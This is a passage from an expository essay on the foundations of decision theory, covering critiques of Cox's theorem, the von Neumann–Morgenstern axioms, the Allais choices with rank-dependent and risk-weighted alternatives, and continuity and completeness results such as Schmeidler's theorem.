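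Cox also needed the rain-and-wind equation to hold for all values, and Halpern found it hard to see this as a natural requirement. As far as he could tell, the only reason to impose either equation on values that never occur is that it provably holds for some values that do. In a 1978 paper, Cox avoided the equations for S by requiring that S(x) = 1 − x, which Halpern considered less compelling. Snow (1999), in the mailing-list post *counterexample to cox*, argued that the 1946 assumption was superfluous by 1978 because Cox now stated explicitly which values beliefs could take and how dense those values were.

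Snow was right about what Cox had written, but Halpern's point matters more for deciding whether the theorem is a reason to use probabilities. An assumption about combining degrees of belief nobody actually has is close to an axiom tailored to the result, unless something outside the proof supports it.

### Filling in the missing values

Paris's 1994 proof, the only fully rigorous one that Halpern knew of, replaces the assumption with a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be four nested events whose successive plausibilities are arbitrarily close to those numbers. The card argument then gives associativity for a dense set of values, and continuity extends it to the rest. This condition requires infinitely many events. Halpern objected that many practical problems involve only finitely many, and that the condition is not natural in any obvious sense.

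He described two ways to make it easier to accept. One is to add irrelevant events, such as tosses of a fair coin, until the missing values occur. Leonard Savage had used a similar device to justify one of his axioms about preferences. Suppose that someone who holds the beliefs in Halpern's table also considers three unrelated wheels of fortune, whose chances of winning are 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. "The third wheel wins", "the last two win" and "all three win" are nested events, and they have the missing sequence of plausibilities. The rule F would have to give "all three win" the values 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19 at once, so no set of beliefs can include both the table and the wheels while following Cox's conditions. But as Halpern noted, this repair requires people to have suitable beliefs about events that never interested them.

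The other way is to require the same F and S for every subject. Each subject can then have finitely many events, as long as the whole collection covers a dense set of values. Halpern thought this was perhaps the most reasonable repair, and that it fitted the views of Cox and of Edwin Jaynes, who made the theorem central to his approach to statistics. Like the other repairs, though, it rules out belief that has only finitely many levels.

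Van Horn defends this universality because a logic that worked for only one subject would be of little use, and mathematics would hardly have progressed if every new field had needed its own rules of inference. He also points out that a single statement can take any of a continuum of plausibilities as the available information changes. For example, measuring the half-life of a radioactive isotope could set the plausibility that a given atom will decay within the next hour to any of infinitely many values. He adds that Halpern never says why anyone would want only finitely many levels of plausibility.

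This is a good reason to impose the density condition on a general method of reasoning, especially one meant to incorporate measured frequencies, but a weaker reason to think that a particular person's beliefs must be probabilities. The detective could answer Van Horn's question by saying that the evidence in most cases doesn't support more than three levels of plausibility. And the only rule that the beliefs in Halpern's table break is about how they would fit with other beliefs.

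### Must plausibility be a single number?

All these versions of the theorem assume that a single real number describes how plausible a statement is. Any two statements are then comparable in plausibility, which Halpern calls a strong assumption. Van Horn regards it as arguably the most fundamental difference between the Bayesian approach and its rivals.

Cox assumed that the belief in a statement's negation is a function S of the belief in the statement. Glenn Shafer rejected this condition in a 1976 book on belief functions. In his theory, someone's belief in a statement does not determine how much they doubt it, so both numbers are needed. A post in the mailing-list thread *Re: About Cox approach* gives an example in which a doctor's belief that a patient does not have lung cancer is 0.95. The doctor's belief that the patient does have it is tiny, and almost all of the remaining 0.05 is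 uncommitted. On learning that the patient has a cough, the doctor might raise the belief in cancer to 0.00001 by drawing on the uncommitted part, and leave the belief in its absence at 0.95. The belief in cancer is therefore not a function of the belief in its absence, as Cox's condition requires. A reply in the same thread defends the condition, but only for theories in which a single number represents belief.

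Shafer argued that a single number can't represent ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius might give each answer a probability of 1/2. But if they list three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets) and give them equal probabilities, the probability of life falls to 1/3. Van Horn replies that the second list contains extra information, that life requires planets, so the two answers reflect different states of knowledge. This removes the inconsistency but doesn't determine which number to use, and Van Horn acknowledges that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no general agreement on which is right.

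Defenders of imprecise probability represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions. Someone who knows only that between 20% and 60% of the balls in an urn are red can report that range for the chance of drawing a red ball. They need not judge that drawing red is more likely than a fair coin landing heads, less likely, or equally likely. Cox's theorem gives defenders of this view no reason to abandon it, because they reject the theorem's first assumption, that a single real number can represent how plausible a proposition is.

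Possibility theory, which Dubois and Prade helped to develop, also uses two numbers for each statement. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) presents both possibility theory and probability as following from the same Cox-style axioms, with possibility theory using the minimum and probability using multiplication and additivity. But one of those axioms requires that negating a statement twice restore its original number, and possibility measures violate it. In possibility theory, at least one of a statement and its negation always has possibility 1. "No rain" therefore has possibility 1 whether rain has possibility 0.3 or 0, so the possibility of "no rain" doesn't determine the possibility of rain.

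Van Horn's main argument for measuring plausibility with a single number is pragmatic. A single number is the simplest option, and theories with two numbers lack the simple, widely used rule of maximizing expected utility. That is a reason to try single numbers first, but consistency doesn't require them. Philippe Smets gave a rival list of axioms that leads to belief functions. Snow argued that Cox never meant to make a single probability distribution obligatory, and that some of Cox's disciples are poor guides to his views.

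### Later derivations

Several authors have tried to derive the laws of probability from simpler assumptions. Maurice Dupré and Frank Tipler did so by assigning plausible values to unknown quantities as well as to statements.

Knuth and Skilling (2018), in *Foundations of Inference*, use neither negation nor continuity. They start from finite sets of statements, and their first axiom requires a statement to get a higher number than any stricter statement that implies it. The associativity of "or" for mutually exclusive statements then leads to addition, and the associativity of chaining implications leads to multiplication. A detective who gives "the butler did it" and "the butler or the cook did it" the same grade, "open", denies the first axiom, although Knuth and Skilling hold that denying a good axiom should be intolerable. They also still need a large supply of values, because their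 equations have to hold for arbitrary values, and they get it by allowing arbitrarily many basic statements.

*Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) shows the role of order more clearly because it begins with complex numbers, which have no natural order to preserve. The rescaling that makes values add up is then unique only up to a one-to-one solution of Cauchy's equation, so the wild functions are no longer ruled out.

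Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives probability on finite sets from four requirements, each of which preserves a property of ordinary logic. One such property is that defining a new symbol doesn't affect the plausibility of statements that don't mention it. Formally, learning something that shares no symbols with A or with the existing information must leave the plausibility of A unchanged. This is the same assumption of independence by default that excluded the rival entropies as rules of inference, and it is equally optional here.

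### Infinitely many possibilities

Cox's theorem gives finite additivity, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. The standard axioms, published by Andrey Kolmogorov in 1933, also require countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite sequences of statements. For example, when a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the first head comes on the first toss with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, and so on. Countable additivity requires these probabilities to add up to the probability that a head ever comes.

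*Rigorizing and Extending the Cox–Jaynes Derivation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) notes that neither Cox nor Jaynes derived countable additivity. Jaynes insisted on starting every problem with a finite set and reaching infinite sets only through well-behaved limits. Terenin and Draper offer new axioms that imply countable additivity, so that Cox's approach can cover the infinite sets of possibilities common in statistics. An extra axiom is needed because some finitely additive probabilities satisfy all of Cox's conditions but violate countable additivity. One of these assigns probability zero to each positive integer and probability one to the set of all of them.

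Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025), in *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, want to give every integer the same probability without treating any as impossible. Infinitely many copies of the same positive real number cannot add up to one, so they use infinitesimals and give up Cox's assumption that plausibilities are real numbers.

Their larger complaint is that the axioms of Cox and Kolmogorov let us calculate one probability from others but don't determine which probabilities to start with. Two people with the same evidence can both satisfy Cox's theorem even if one gives a bridge a 1% chance of collapsing and the other gives it a 40% chance. Fiorillo and colleagues address this by requiring equal probabilities for all indivisible possibilities. Anyone who distinguishes only two possibilities, that the sun will rise tomorrow and that it won't, must then give each a probability of 1/2.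 They accept this result and attribute it to the choice of possibilities, so Shafer's question about Sirius becomes a question about which possibilities to list. They say the only major remaining challenge is to list the possibilities precisely.

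## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem

Van Horn defended single-number plausibilities partly because they let people maximize expected utility, a rule with its own uniqueness theorem. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern introduced the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). It assumes the probabilities are known and addresses how someone should rank lotteries over outcomes.

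### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B if it is better, and A ~ B if the two are equally good. Let pA + (1 − p)C be the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. For all lotteries A, B and C, the axioms are:

1. Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
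4. Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change which is preferred. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking.

The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the lottery with the higher expected utility is always preferred. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out, the theorem also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries is as good as a single lottery with the same overall chances of each outcome.

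There are many versions of the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list didn't include independence. They assumed it implicitly by treating equally good options as interchangeable, and other economists made it explicit over the following years. It became the most disputed of the four axioms.

### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and let b be the best and w the worst. If b and w are equally good, then all lotteries are equally good and any constant utility function represents the preferences, so assume b ≻ w.

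First, a higher chance of b is better when the only alternative is w. A 70% chance of b and a 50% chance of b differ in only 20% of cases, where the first gives b and the second gives w. Independence lets us ignore the other 80%.

Every outcome x is exactly as good as some mixture of b and w. As the chance of b rises from 0 to 1, the mixture goes from no better than x to no worse, so some probability divides the worse mixtures from the better ones. If the mixture at that probability were better than x, then by continuity it would still be better with slightly more w, so the dividing probability would have to be lower. By the same reasoning, the mixture can't be worse than x. We call the dividing probability u(x).

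Finally, take any lottery and replace each outcome x with its equally good mixture. By independence, each replacement leaves the lottery as good as before. Only b and w remain, and the total chance of b is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

which is the expected utility. Since a higher chance of b is better, the lottery with the higher expected utility is preferred.

For example, someone may prefer a concert to a film and a film to staying at home, and find the film exactly as good as a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying at home. If the concert has utility 1 and staying at home has utility 0, the film has utility 0.6.

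| Lottery | Concert | Film | Home | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.62 |
| M | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.59 |

L is as good as a 62% chance of the concert and M is as good as a 59% chance, so this person must prefer L.

### What is unique

The values 1 for the concert and 0 for home were arbitrary. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences by expected utility must also put the film 60% of the way from home to the concert. Choosing values for home and the concert therefore determines every other value, so u is unique up to its unit and zero point.

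But this uniqueness depends on combining utilities by a weighted arithmetic average. Let v = exp(u), so that the concert, film and home have values of about 2.72, 1.82 and 1, and rank lotteries by the weighted geometric mean

v(x₁)^p₁ · v(x₂)^p₂ ⋯ v(xₙ)^pₙ.

This equals exp(p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)), which increases with expected utility, so it ranks all lotteries the same way. L scores 1.86 and M scores 1.80. The arithmetic average of v would wrongly rank M above L, at 1.98 to 1.92.

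The two descriptions differ in the size of the steps between outcomes. Going from home to the film is a bigger improvement than going from the film to the concert on the scale u (0.6 against 0.4), but a smaller one on the scale v (0.82 against 0.90). No choice between lotteries could show which description is correct.

This matters for ethics because John Harsanyi used the theorem to argue that the overall good is the sum of people's utilities. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem doesn't show that u, rather than some increasing function of it, measures how well someone's life is going. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably didn't pick out one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to make them precise by using u. If so, Harsanyi's choice of scale was not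 a mistake, but the older concept of well-being didn't require it.

Philosophers have used similar redescriptions to question whether representation theorems reveal anyone's state of mind. They mostly discuss theorems like Savage's, which also yield probabilities. In 2000 Lyle Zynda pointed out that someone who maximizes expected utility with probabilities p also maximizes a different quantity with degrees of belief c = 9p + 1. These degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, which violates the laws of probability. The quantity is the sum of c·u − u over the possible events, which equals nine times the expected utility, so the preferences are the same. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds a version with degrees of belief 10^p that uses multiplication instead of addition.

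Zynda concluded that only what all such representations have in common is real, for instance that someone thinks rain more likely than snow. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that there would then be no fact about whether the person thinks rain *much* more likely, although such facts help to explain why people hesitate over some bets and not others. They note that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They conclude that the theorems can't support claims about minds without the further premise that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the ones the person actually has.

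They argue that this premise is unsupported if it is a claim about psychology and trivial if it is a definition of "utility" and "degree of belief". Under that definition, the advice to maximize expected utility is empty, because anyone who has utilities already follows it.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends a middle position. Lengths can be measured on a scale where joining two rods multiplies their numbers instead of adding them, and nobody would think that this changes the rods. Likewise, expressing beliefs as 10^p with a multiplicative rule changes only their format. The same is true of the geometric mean, because ratios of differences between logarithms of v express the same thing as ratios of differences in u. This is a good answer to the worry that the two formats describe different minds, but it doesn't show that either format measures how strongly someone wants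 to go to the concert.

### The Allais choices

Independence makes preferences linear in probability. Moving one percentage point of probability from home to the concert adds 0.01 to the value of a lottery, whatever else it contains. Without independence, the other axioms, with a slightly stronger form of continuity, still allow each lottery to be given a number that matches its place in the ranking, but that number need not be a probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

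In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that lead many people to violate independence. In the usual dollar version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

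Many people choose A, the certain $1 million, over B, but choose D over C because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices, because preferring A to B requires 0.11u($1 million) to exceed 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing), and preferring D to C requires the reverse.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a version with smaller, hypothetical amounts in 1979. They found that 82% of their subjects preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When they removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred the 33% chance of 2,500 to the 34% chance of 2,400.

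Such results led economists to look for other theories. By the time of the survey *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000), there were well over ten alternatives.

### Weakening independence

Replacing each probability p with a weight w(p) is an obvious way to accommodate the Allais choices, but it can rank an option above one that can't pay less and may pay more. If w(p) = p², a certain £100 has a weight of 1, while a coin toss between £100 and £101 has a total weight of only ½, so the certain £100 would be preferred.

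In 1982 the economist John Quiggin avoided this problem by applying w to the probability of getting *at least* a certain outcome. With outcomes ordered from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), the rank-dependent utility of a lottery is

u(xₙ) + Σ w(pᵢ*)(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₊₁)),

where i runs from 1 to n − 1 and pᵢ* is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The formula starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by w of the chance of getting it. If w(p) = p, the result is expected utility.

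Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and that w(p) = p². Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² ≈ 0.990, while C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. So A is better than B and D is better than C, which matches the usual Allais choices.

Quiggin kept completeness, transitivity, continuity and the requirement never to choose a lottery that another one beats at every prize level. His replacement for independence compares two lotteries with the same list of probabilities and with their outcomes arranged in order. It replaces each pair of corresponding outcomes with a sure outcome that is as good as a coin toss between them, and requires the new lottery to be exactly as good as a coin toss between the sure equivalents of the two original lotteries.

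This axiom also forces w(½) to be ½. That rules out w(p) = p², although rank-dependence itself doesn't require a probability of ½ to keep its ordinary weight. Later authors found axioms that allow any increasing w.

The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same formula as a theory of rational choice. In risk-weighted expected utility, the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief, and a risk function r takes the place of w. For a gamble that gives a good outcome g if E happens and a bad outcome h otherwise, the value is

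u(h) + r(p(E))(u(g) − u(h)).

A person with r(p) = p² gives a 50% chance of improvement only a quarter of the weight of a certain one. In Buchak's view, people have to decide how much a chance of doing better should count against the risk of doing worse, and r represents that decision rather than a mistake about probabilities.

Buchak's axioms include versions of completeness, transitivity and continuity, along with two less familiar conditions. The first requires that a person's preference between betting on one event and betting on another not depend on the size of the prizes or on what happens if neither event occurs. This ensures that the preferences determine probabilities. The second concerns trade-offs. One can compare two improvements in a prize by checking whether each makes up for the same loss elsewhere in a gamble. This comparison must give the same result in every gamble, as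 long as the changes don't alter which events have the better outcomes. Without this restriction, the axioms lead back to expected utility.

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that the theorem for Buchak's theory gives unique probabilities, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique up to its unit and zero point. Expected utility theory also has a uniqueness theorem, so having one can't be a reason to prefer either theory.

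The two theories can also imply different utilities for the same choice. If someone finds the film as good as a 60% chance of the concert, the film's utility is 0.6 under expected utility theory. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², it is 0.36, and the rest of the film's appeal comes from caution. Further choices will usually show whether r is linear, but only if the probabilities are fixed independently. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that one can redescribe any expected-utility maximizer as someone with different, generally non-additive degrees of belief and a risk function that exactly cancels the difference. Unlike the change to 10^p, this appears to describe a different psychology, even though the preferences are the same.

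Meacham and Weisberg cite evidence that rank-dependent and related theories predict human choices better than expected utility theory does. This counts against the independence axiom as a description of how people choose, but not necessarily as a standard for how they should choose.

### The case for independence

The main defence of independence as a standard comes from Savage's sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win.

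In the Allais choices, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. If tickets on which both options pay the same are irrelevant, anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D. Savage at first chose A and D, but changed his mind after laying out the tickets this way. The economist Paul Samuelson added that prizes in a lottery can't complement each other as tea and milk do, because the winner gets only one of them.

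Samuelson's point is right about the prizes, but someone who chooses A may care about a feature of the whole option, which is that it guarantees they win something. Whether there is a guarantee to lose depends on what tickets 12 to 100 pay. In the first choice, getting nothing on ticket 1 removes the guarantee, while in the second it only slightly lowers an already small chance of winning. Giving weight to guarantees as such violates the sure-thing principle, but that doesn't show what is wrong with doing so.

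A stronger defence relies on decisions made in stages. Suppose someone first learns whether their ticket is numbered 12 to 100. If it is, they get the shared prize. Otherwise, they choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the certain million amounts to choosing A when the shared prize is $1 million, and C when it is nothing. A person with the usual Allais preferences therefore plans to take the certain million in the first case and gamble in the second. But once they know their ticket is numbered 1 to 11, they face the same choice in both cases, so if they choose the same way in both, they abandon one of their plans.

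The person with r(p) = p² gambles after planning not to, because at the second stage the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.65 and the certain million is worth 1. In advance, they would have paid a little to prevent this, and some money pumps exploit such reversals. Peter Hammond turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument that people who carry out their plans, and who look only at what lies ahead when they choose, must maximize expected utility.

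Machina (1989) rejected the second condition in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. Considering only the prospects ahead means treating risks already run as irrelevant. People who reject independence care about how a lottery's possible outcomes fit together, so they have no reason to ignore the outcomes that might have happened. If they still consider those outcomes, they can play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, as planned.

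Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Her preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. When Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin demands another because his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She can answer that he has already had his chance.

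The reply shows that the argument from stages assumes much of what it is meant to prove, because disregarding the branches that didn't happen is close to the sure-thing principle. But Machina's position also has the awkward consequence that two people with the same tastes and the same prospects may have to choose differently because of gambles they took years ago. That is easy to accept when the earlier risk was part of the same decision, as with the coin, but harder when it was a forgotten lottery ticket.

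Defenders of expected utility can instead describe the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abigail simply gets the treat" are different outcomes, and a mother who prefers the first needn't violate independence. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can.

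But if outcomes may include any feature of the lottery they come from, different lotteries need not share any outcomes, and independence no longer rules out any pattern of choices between them. This also creates a problem for the proof, which needs preferences over every mixture of outcomes, including impossible ones such as a coin toss that gives Abigail the treat without a coin toss.

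## Continuity conditions that carry more than they seem to

Critics of expected utility theory mostly attack independence and completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted whether completeness should be treated as valid. Continuity, the last of the four axioms, is usually treated as a technical convenience. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) quotes the decision theorist Peter Wakker's remark that assumptions of this kind "merely serve to make mathematical machinery work smoothly". That is roughly true if the other three axioms hold, but badly wrong if completeness is not assumed, because two continuity conditions that look harmless can together imply that a person can compare any two options.

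### Preferences without continuity

Suppose the operator of a dam ranks plans by the probability that the dam survives the year, and considers expected revenue only to break ties. A plan with a 99.99% chance of survival and £2 million in revenue beats one with a 99.98% chance and £50 million. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate continuity. The operator prefers a safe £3 million to a safe £2 million, and prefers both to a failure. Yet adding any chance of failure to the safe £3 million makes it worse than the safe £2 million.

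We can't represent this ranking by giving each plan a single numerical score. For each probability of survival, the plans earning £2 million and £3 million would need different scores, with an interval between them. The intervals for different probabilities couldn't overlap, so each would contain a rational number that none of the others did. But there are more probabilities between 0 and 1 than rational numbers.

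Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 what the other three axioms imply without continuity. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem, each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of one. The expected values of these lists then rank lotteries as a dictionary orders words. The first entry decides unless it is equal for both lotteries, in which case the second decides, and so on. Economists call such preferences lexicographic.

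For the dam, the list is the probability of survival and the expected revenue. The first entry is unique up to its unit and zero point. The second is less tightly fixed, because one can also add any multiple of the first to it. In effect, the theorem doesn't determine how much revenue a failed dam counts as earning. This is harmless because the operator compares revenues only between plans with the same chance of failure.

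Shakerinava and colleagues give an axiom that leads to a list of exactly two utilities. They assume that any chance of one outcome, such as a critical safety failure, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that outcome, and that continuity holds among the safe lotteries. They propose using such lists in reinforcement learning, where developers normally give an agent a single reward.

Even without continuity, a single utility function captures most of the ranking. *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"* calls one lottery much better than another if it stays better after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities of both. If there are finitely many outcomes and the other three axioms hold, a real-valued utility function, unique up to its unit and zero point, gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another exactly when it is much better. For the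 dam, this function is the probability of survival. Continuity only adds that lotteries with equal expected utility are equally good.

Game theory needs continuity more. In matching pennies, Ann wins a point from Bob if their coins match and loses one if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Now give Ann a bonus, at Bob's expense, whenever she shows heads, but let both care about it only when expected points are equal. If both still choose heads half the time, Ann's expected points are zero whatever she does, so she will always show heads to get the bonus, and Bob will then always show tails. No other pair of strategies is an equilibrium either, because none is one for the points alone. If the bonus were worth a small fraction ε of a point, Bob could restore the equilibrium by showing heads with probability ½ − ε/4. But this bonus is worth less than any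 fraction of a point, so he would need a probability infinitesimally below ½, and no real number is. Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, pointed out that finite zero-sum games can lack an equilibrium when utilities violate continuity, contrary to Robert Thrall's earlier claim that such utilities were perfectly satisfactory for game theory.

### Schmeidler's theorem

Without completeness, two options can be incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If two jobs are equally good, a small pay rise in one makes it better than the other, but incomparable jobs may remain incomparable after the rise.

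Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, took little more than a page to prove that continuity can rule out incomparability altogether. The theorem uses two continuity conditions:

- If a series of options, each at least as good as y, approaches a limit, then the limit is at least as good as y. The same holds for options that are at most as good as y.
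- If x is better than y, then every option close enough to x is better than y, and x is better than every option close enough to y.

The first condition makes certain sets of options closed, and the second makes others open. Schmeidler also assumed that the space of options is connected, meaning that one can't divide it into two non-empty open sets. Quantities of goods form a connected space, and so do the lotteries over a given set of prizes. If preferences are transitive, satisfy both conditions and rank at least one option above another, they must be complete.

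To prove this, suppose that v and w are incomparable, and consider the set of options that are worse than both. These are also the options that are at most as good as both, because an option exactly as good as one of them and at most as good as the other would make v and w comparable. The set is open by the first description and closed by the second. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The set doesn't contain v, so it must be empty, and no option is worse than both v and w. By the same argument, none is better than both.

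Now take any x that is better than some y. The options that are better than y or worse than x again form a set that is both open and closed. This time the set isn't empty, so it contains every option, including v. Suppose v is better than y. Applying the same result to v and y shows that w is better than y or worse than v. Since v and w are incomparable, w must be better than y. But then y is worse than both v and w, which is impossible. If v is instead worse than x, a similar argument shows that x is better than both v and w, which is also impossible.

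*A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness* (Giarlotta and Watson, 2020) shows that choosing a different notion of closeness between options cannot avoid this problem. The preferences determine which sets have to be open, and if the preferences are incomplete and nontrivial, those sets already disconnect the space.

### Two criteria for choosing a job

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved a version for lotteries over finitely many prizes. Independence makes the theorem easier to apply, because conditions on mixtures of two lotteries then imply Schmeidler's conditions for the whole space. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extended the result to infinitely many prizes and separated three conditions on lotteries x, y and z:

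- Archimedean axiom: if x ≻ y ≻ z, then (1 − ε)x + εz ≻ y for some ε strictly between 0 and 1.
- Strengthened Archimedean axiom: if x ≻ y, then the same is true for every z, including any that is incomparable with y.
- Mixture continuity: if εx + (1 − ε)y ≻ z for every ε above 0 and up to 1, then y ≽ z.

For nontrivial, transitive preferences that satisfy independence, any two of mixture continuity, the strengthened Archimedean axiom and completeness imply the third. With the ordinary Archimedean axiom instead, mixture continuity allows two options to be incomparable, but only if nothing is better than both and nothing is worse than both. For example, someone might compare jobs by pay, but only when the jobs are exactly equally interesting. But as McCarthy and Mikkola note, people who struggle to compare two real options can usually imagine a third that is better than both.

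Suppose someone scores jobs from 0 to 10 for pay and for interest, and considers one job at least as good as another only if both its scores are at least as high. This person compares uncertain prospects by their expected scores. Jobs with scores of (7, 3) and (3, 7) are then incomparable, while (8, 8) is better than both. Mixture continuity holds, because a score that is at least 5 at every step towards a limit is also at least 5 in the limit.

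The Archimedean axiom fails. A job scoring (7, 5) is better than one scoring (6, 5), which is better than one scoring (0, 0). But a one-in-a-million chance of getting the worst job instead of the best lowers the expected scores to (6.999993, 4.999995). Expected interest is then slightly below 5, so the gamble is not better than the job scoring (6, 5). Any smaller nonzero chance of the worst job would have the same effect.

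A stricter job seeker, who prefers one job to another only if it scores higher on both criteria, has the opposite problem. A small enough change never reverses this preference, so both Archimedean axioms hold. But mixture continuity fails, because a job scoring (6 + ε, 7) is better than one scoring (6, 5) for every positive ε, but a job scoring (6, 7) is not.

| One job is better if it has | Mixture continuity | Archimedean axiom | Complete |
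|---|---|---|---|
| no lower score, and at least one higher | yes | no | no |
| two higher scores | no | yes | no |
| a higher total | yes | yes | yes |

Together, the two continuity conditions rule out both people who keep pay and interest separate, and allow only someone who trades one against the other at a fixed rate.

### An impossibility result

McCarthy and Mikkola think their theorem should count as an impossibility result. Many people want to allow incomplete preferences while excluding infinitesimal differences in value, and the theorem shows that they can't impose both of the continuity conditions that exclude such differences. When preferences are complete, the two conditions are equivalent, so it didn't matter which one an author chose. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, find that economists have used "continuous" for several different conditions.

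One of the five responses McCarthy and Mikkola suggest is to argue that either the Archimedean axiom or mixture continuity is more plausible than the other. They doubt that this is possible in the abstract, but the job-seeker examples suggest that it is possible in particular cases. The first job seeker's preferences violate the Archimedean axiom without treating any job as infinitely bad. A tiny chance of the worst job matters because it lowers expected interest, and this person has no rate at which higher pay makes up for lower interest. The usual defence of the axiom, that nothing is infinitely worse than anything else, therefore doesn't apply. Mixture continuity is easier to accept here, since it is odd to prefer every job that pays slightly more than 6 but not the one that pays exactly 6.

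Theorists could also develop a separate theory for each condition and see which conclusions depend on the choice, or choose the condition with the more convenient representation theorem. They could instead change how strict and weak preference are related. For example, they could define "better" to mean scoring higher on both criteria, and "at least as good" to mean scoring no lower on either. A job scoring (7, 5) would then be at least as good as one scoring (6, 5), but not better, even though the reverse comparison fails. This makes both kinds of continuity compatible with incompleteness, but it gives "better" an unusual meaning.

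The last response is to accept both conditions and treat the theorem as a new argument for completeness, or even against independence. But rejecting independence wouldn't allow incomplete preferences. *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets* (Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık 2018) derives completeness from similar continuity conditions without independence, using only a weakened form of transitivity.

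Expected utility theory can do without completeness. In the version that McCarthy and colleagues study, a person has a set of utility functions and considers one lottery at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The first job seeker has two, one for pay and one for interest. Preferences can be represented this way only if they satisfy mixture continuity. With finitely many outcomes, mixture continuity and independence together guarantee such a representation, but McCarthy and colleagues show that they don't always do so when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions.

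### Testing and classifying the axioms

No finite number of choices can refute continuity. Suppose a dam operator repeatedly refuses to accept a slightly higher risk of failure for more revenue. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer who values the dam highly enough would make the same choices. Continuity requires only that some risk be small enough to accept, and that risk may be smaller than any the operator has faced.

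However, continuity can be refuted in combination with other assumptions. Khan and Uyanık imagine someone who chooses 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2. If this person is never indifferent between different amounts, their preferences can't be continuous. When two amounts vary without ever becoming equal, a complete and continuous preference can't switch from the larger to the smaller without passing through a tie. Khan and Uyanık prove that completeness isn't needed here either. Wakker drew a similar conclusion from another example, and recommended judging such conditions together rather than one at a time.

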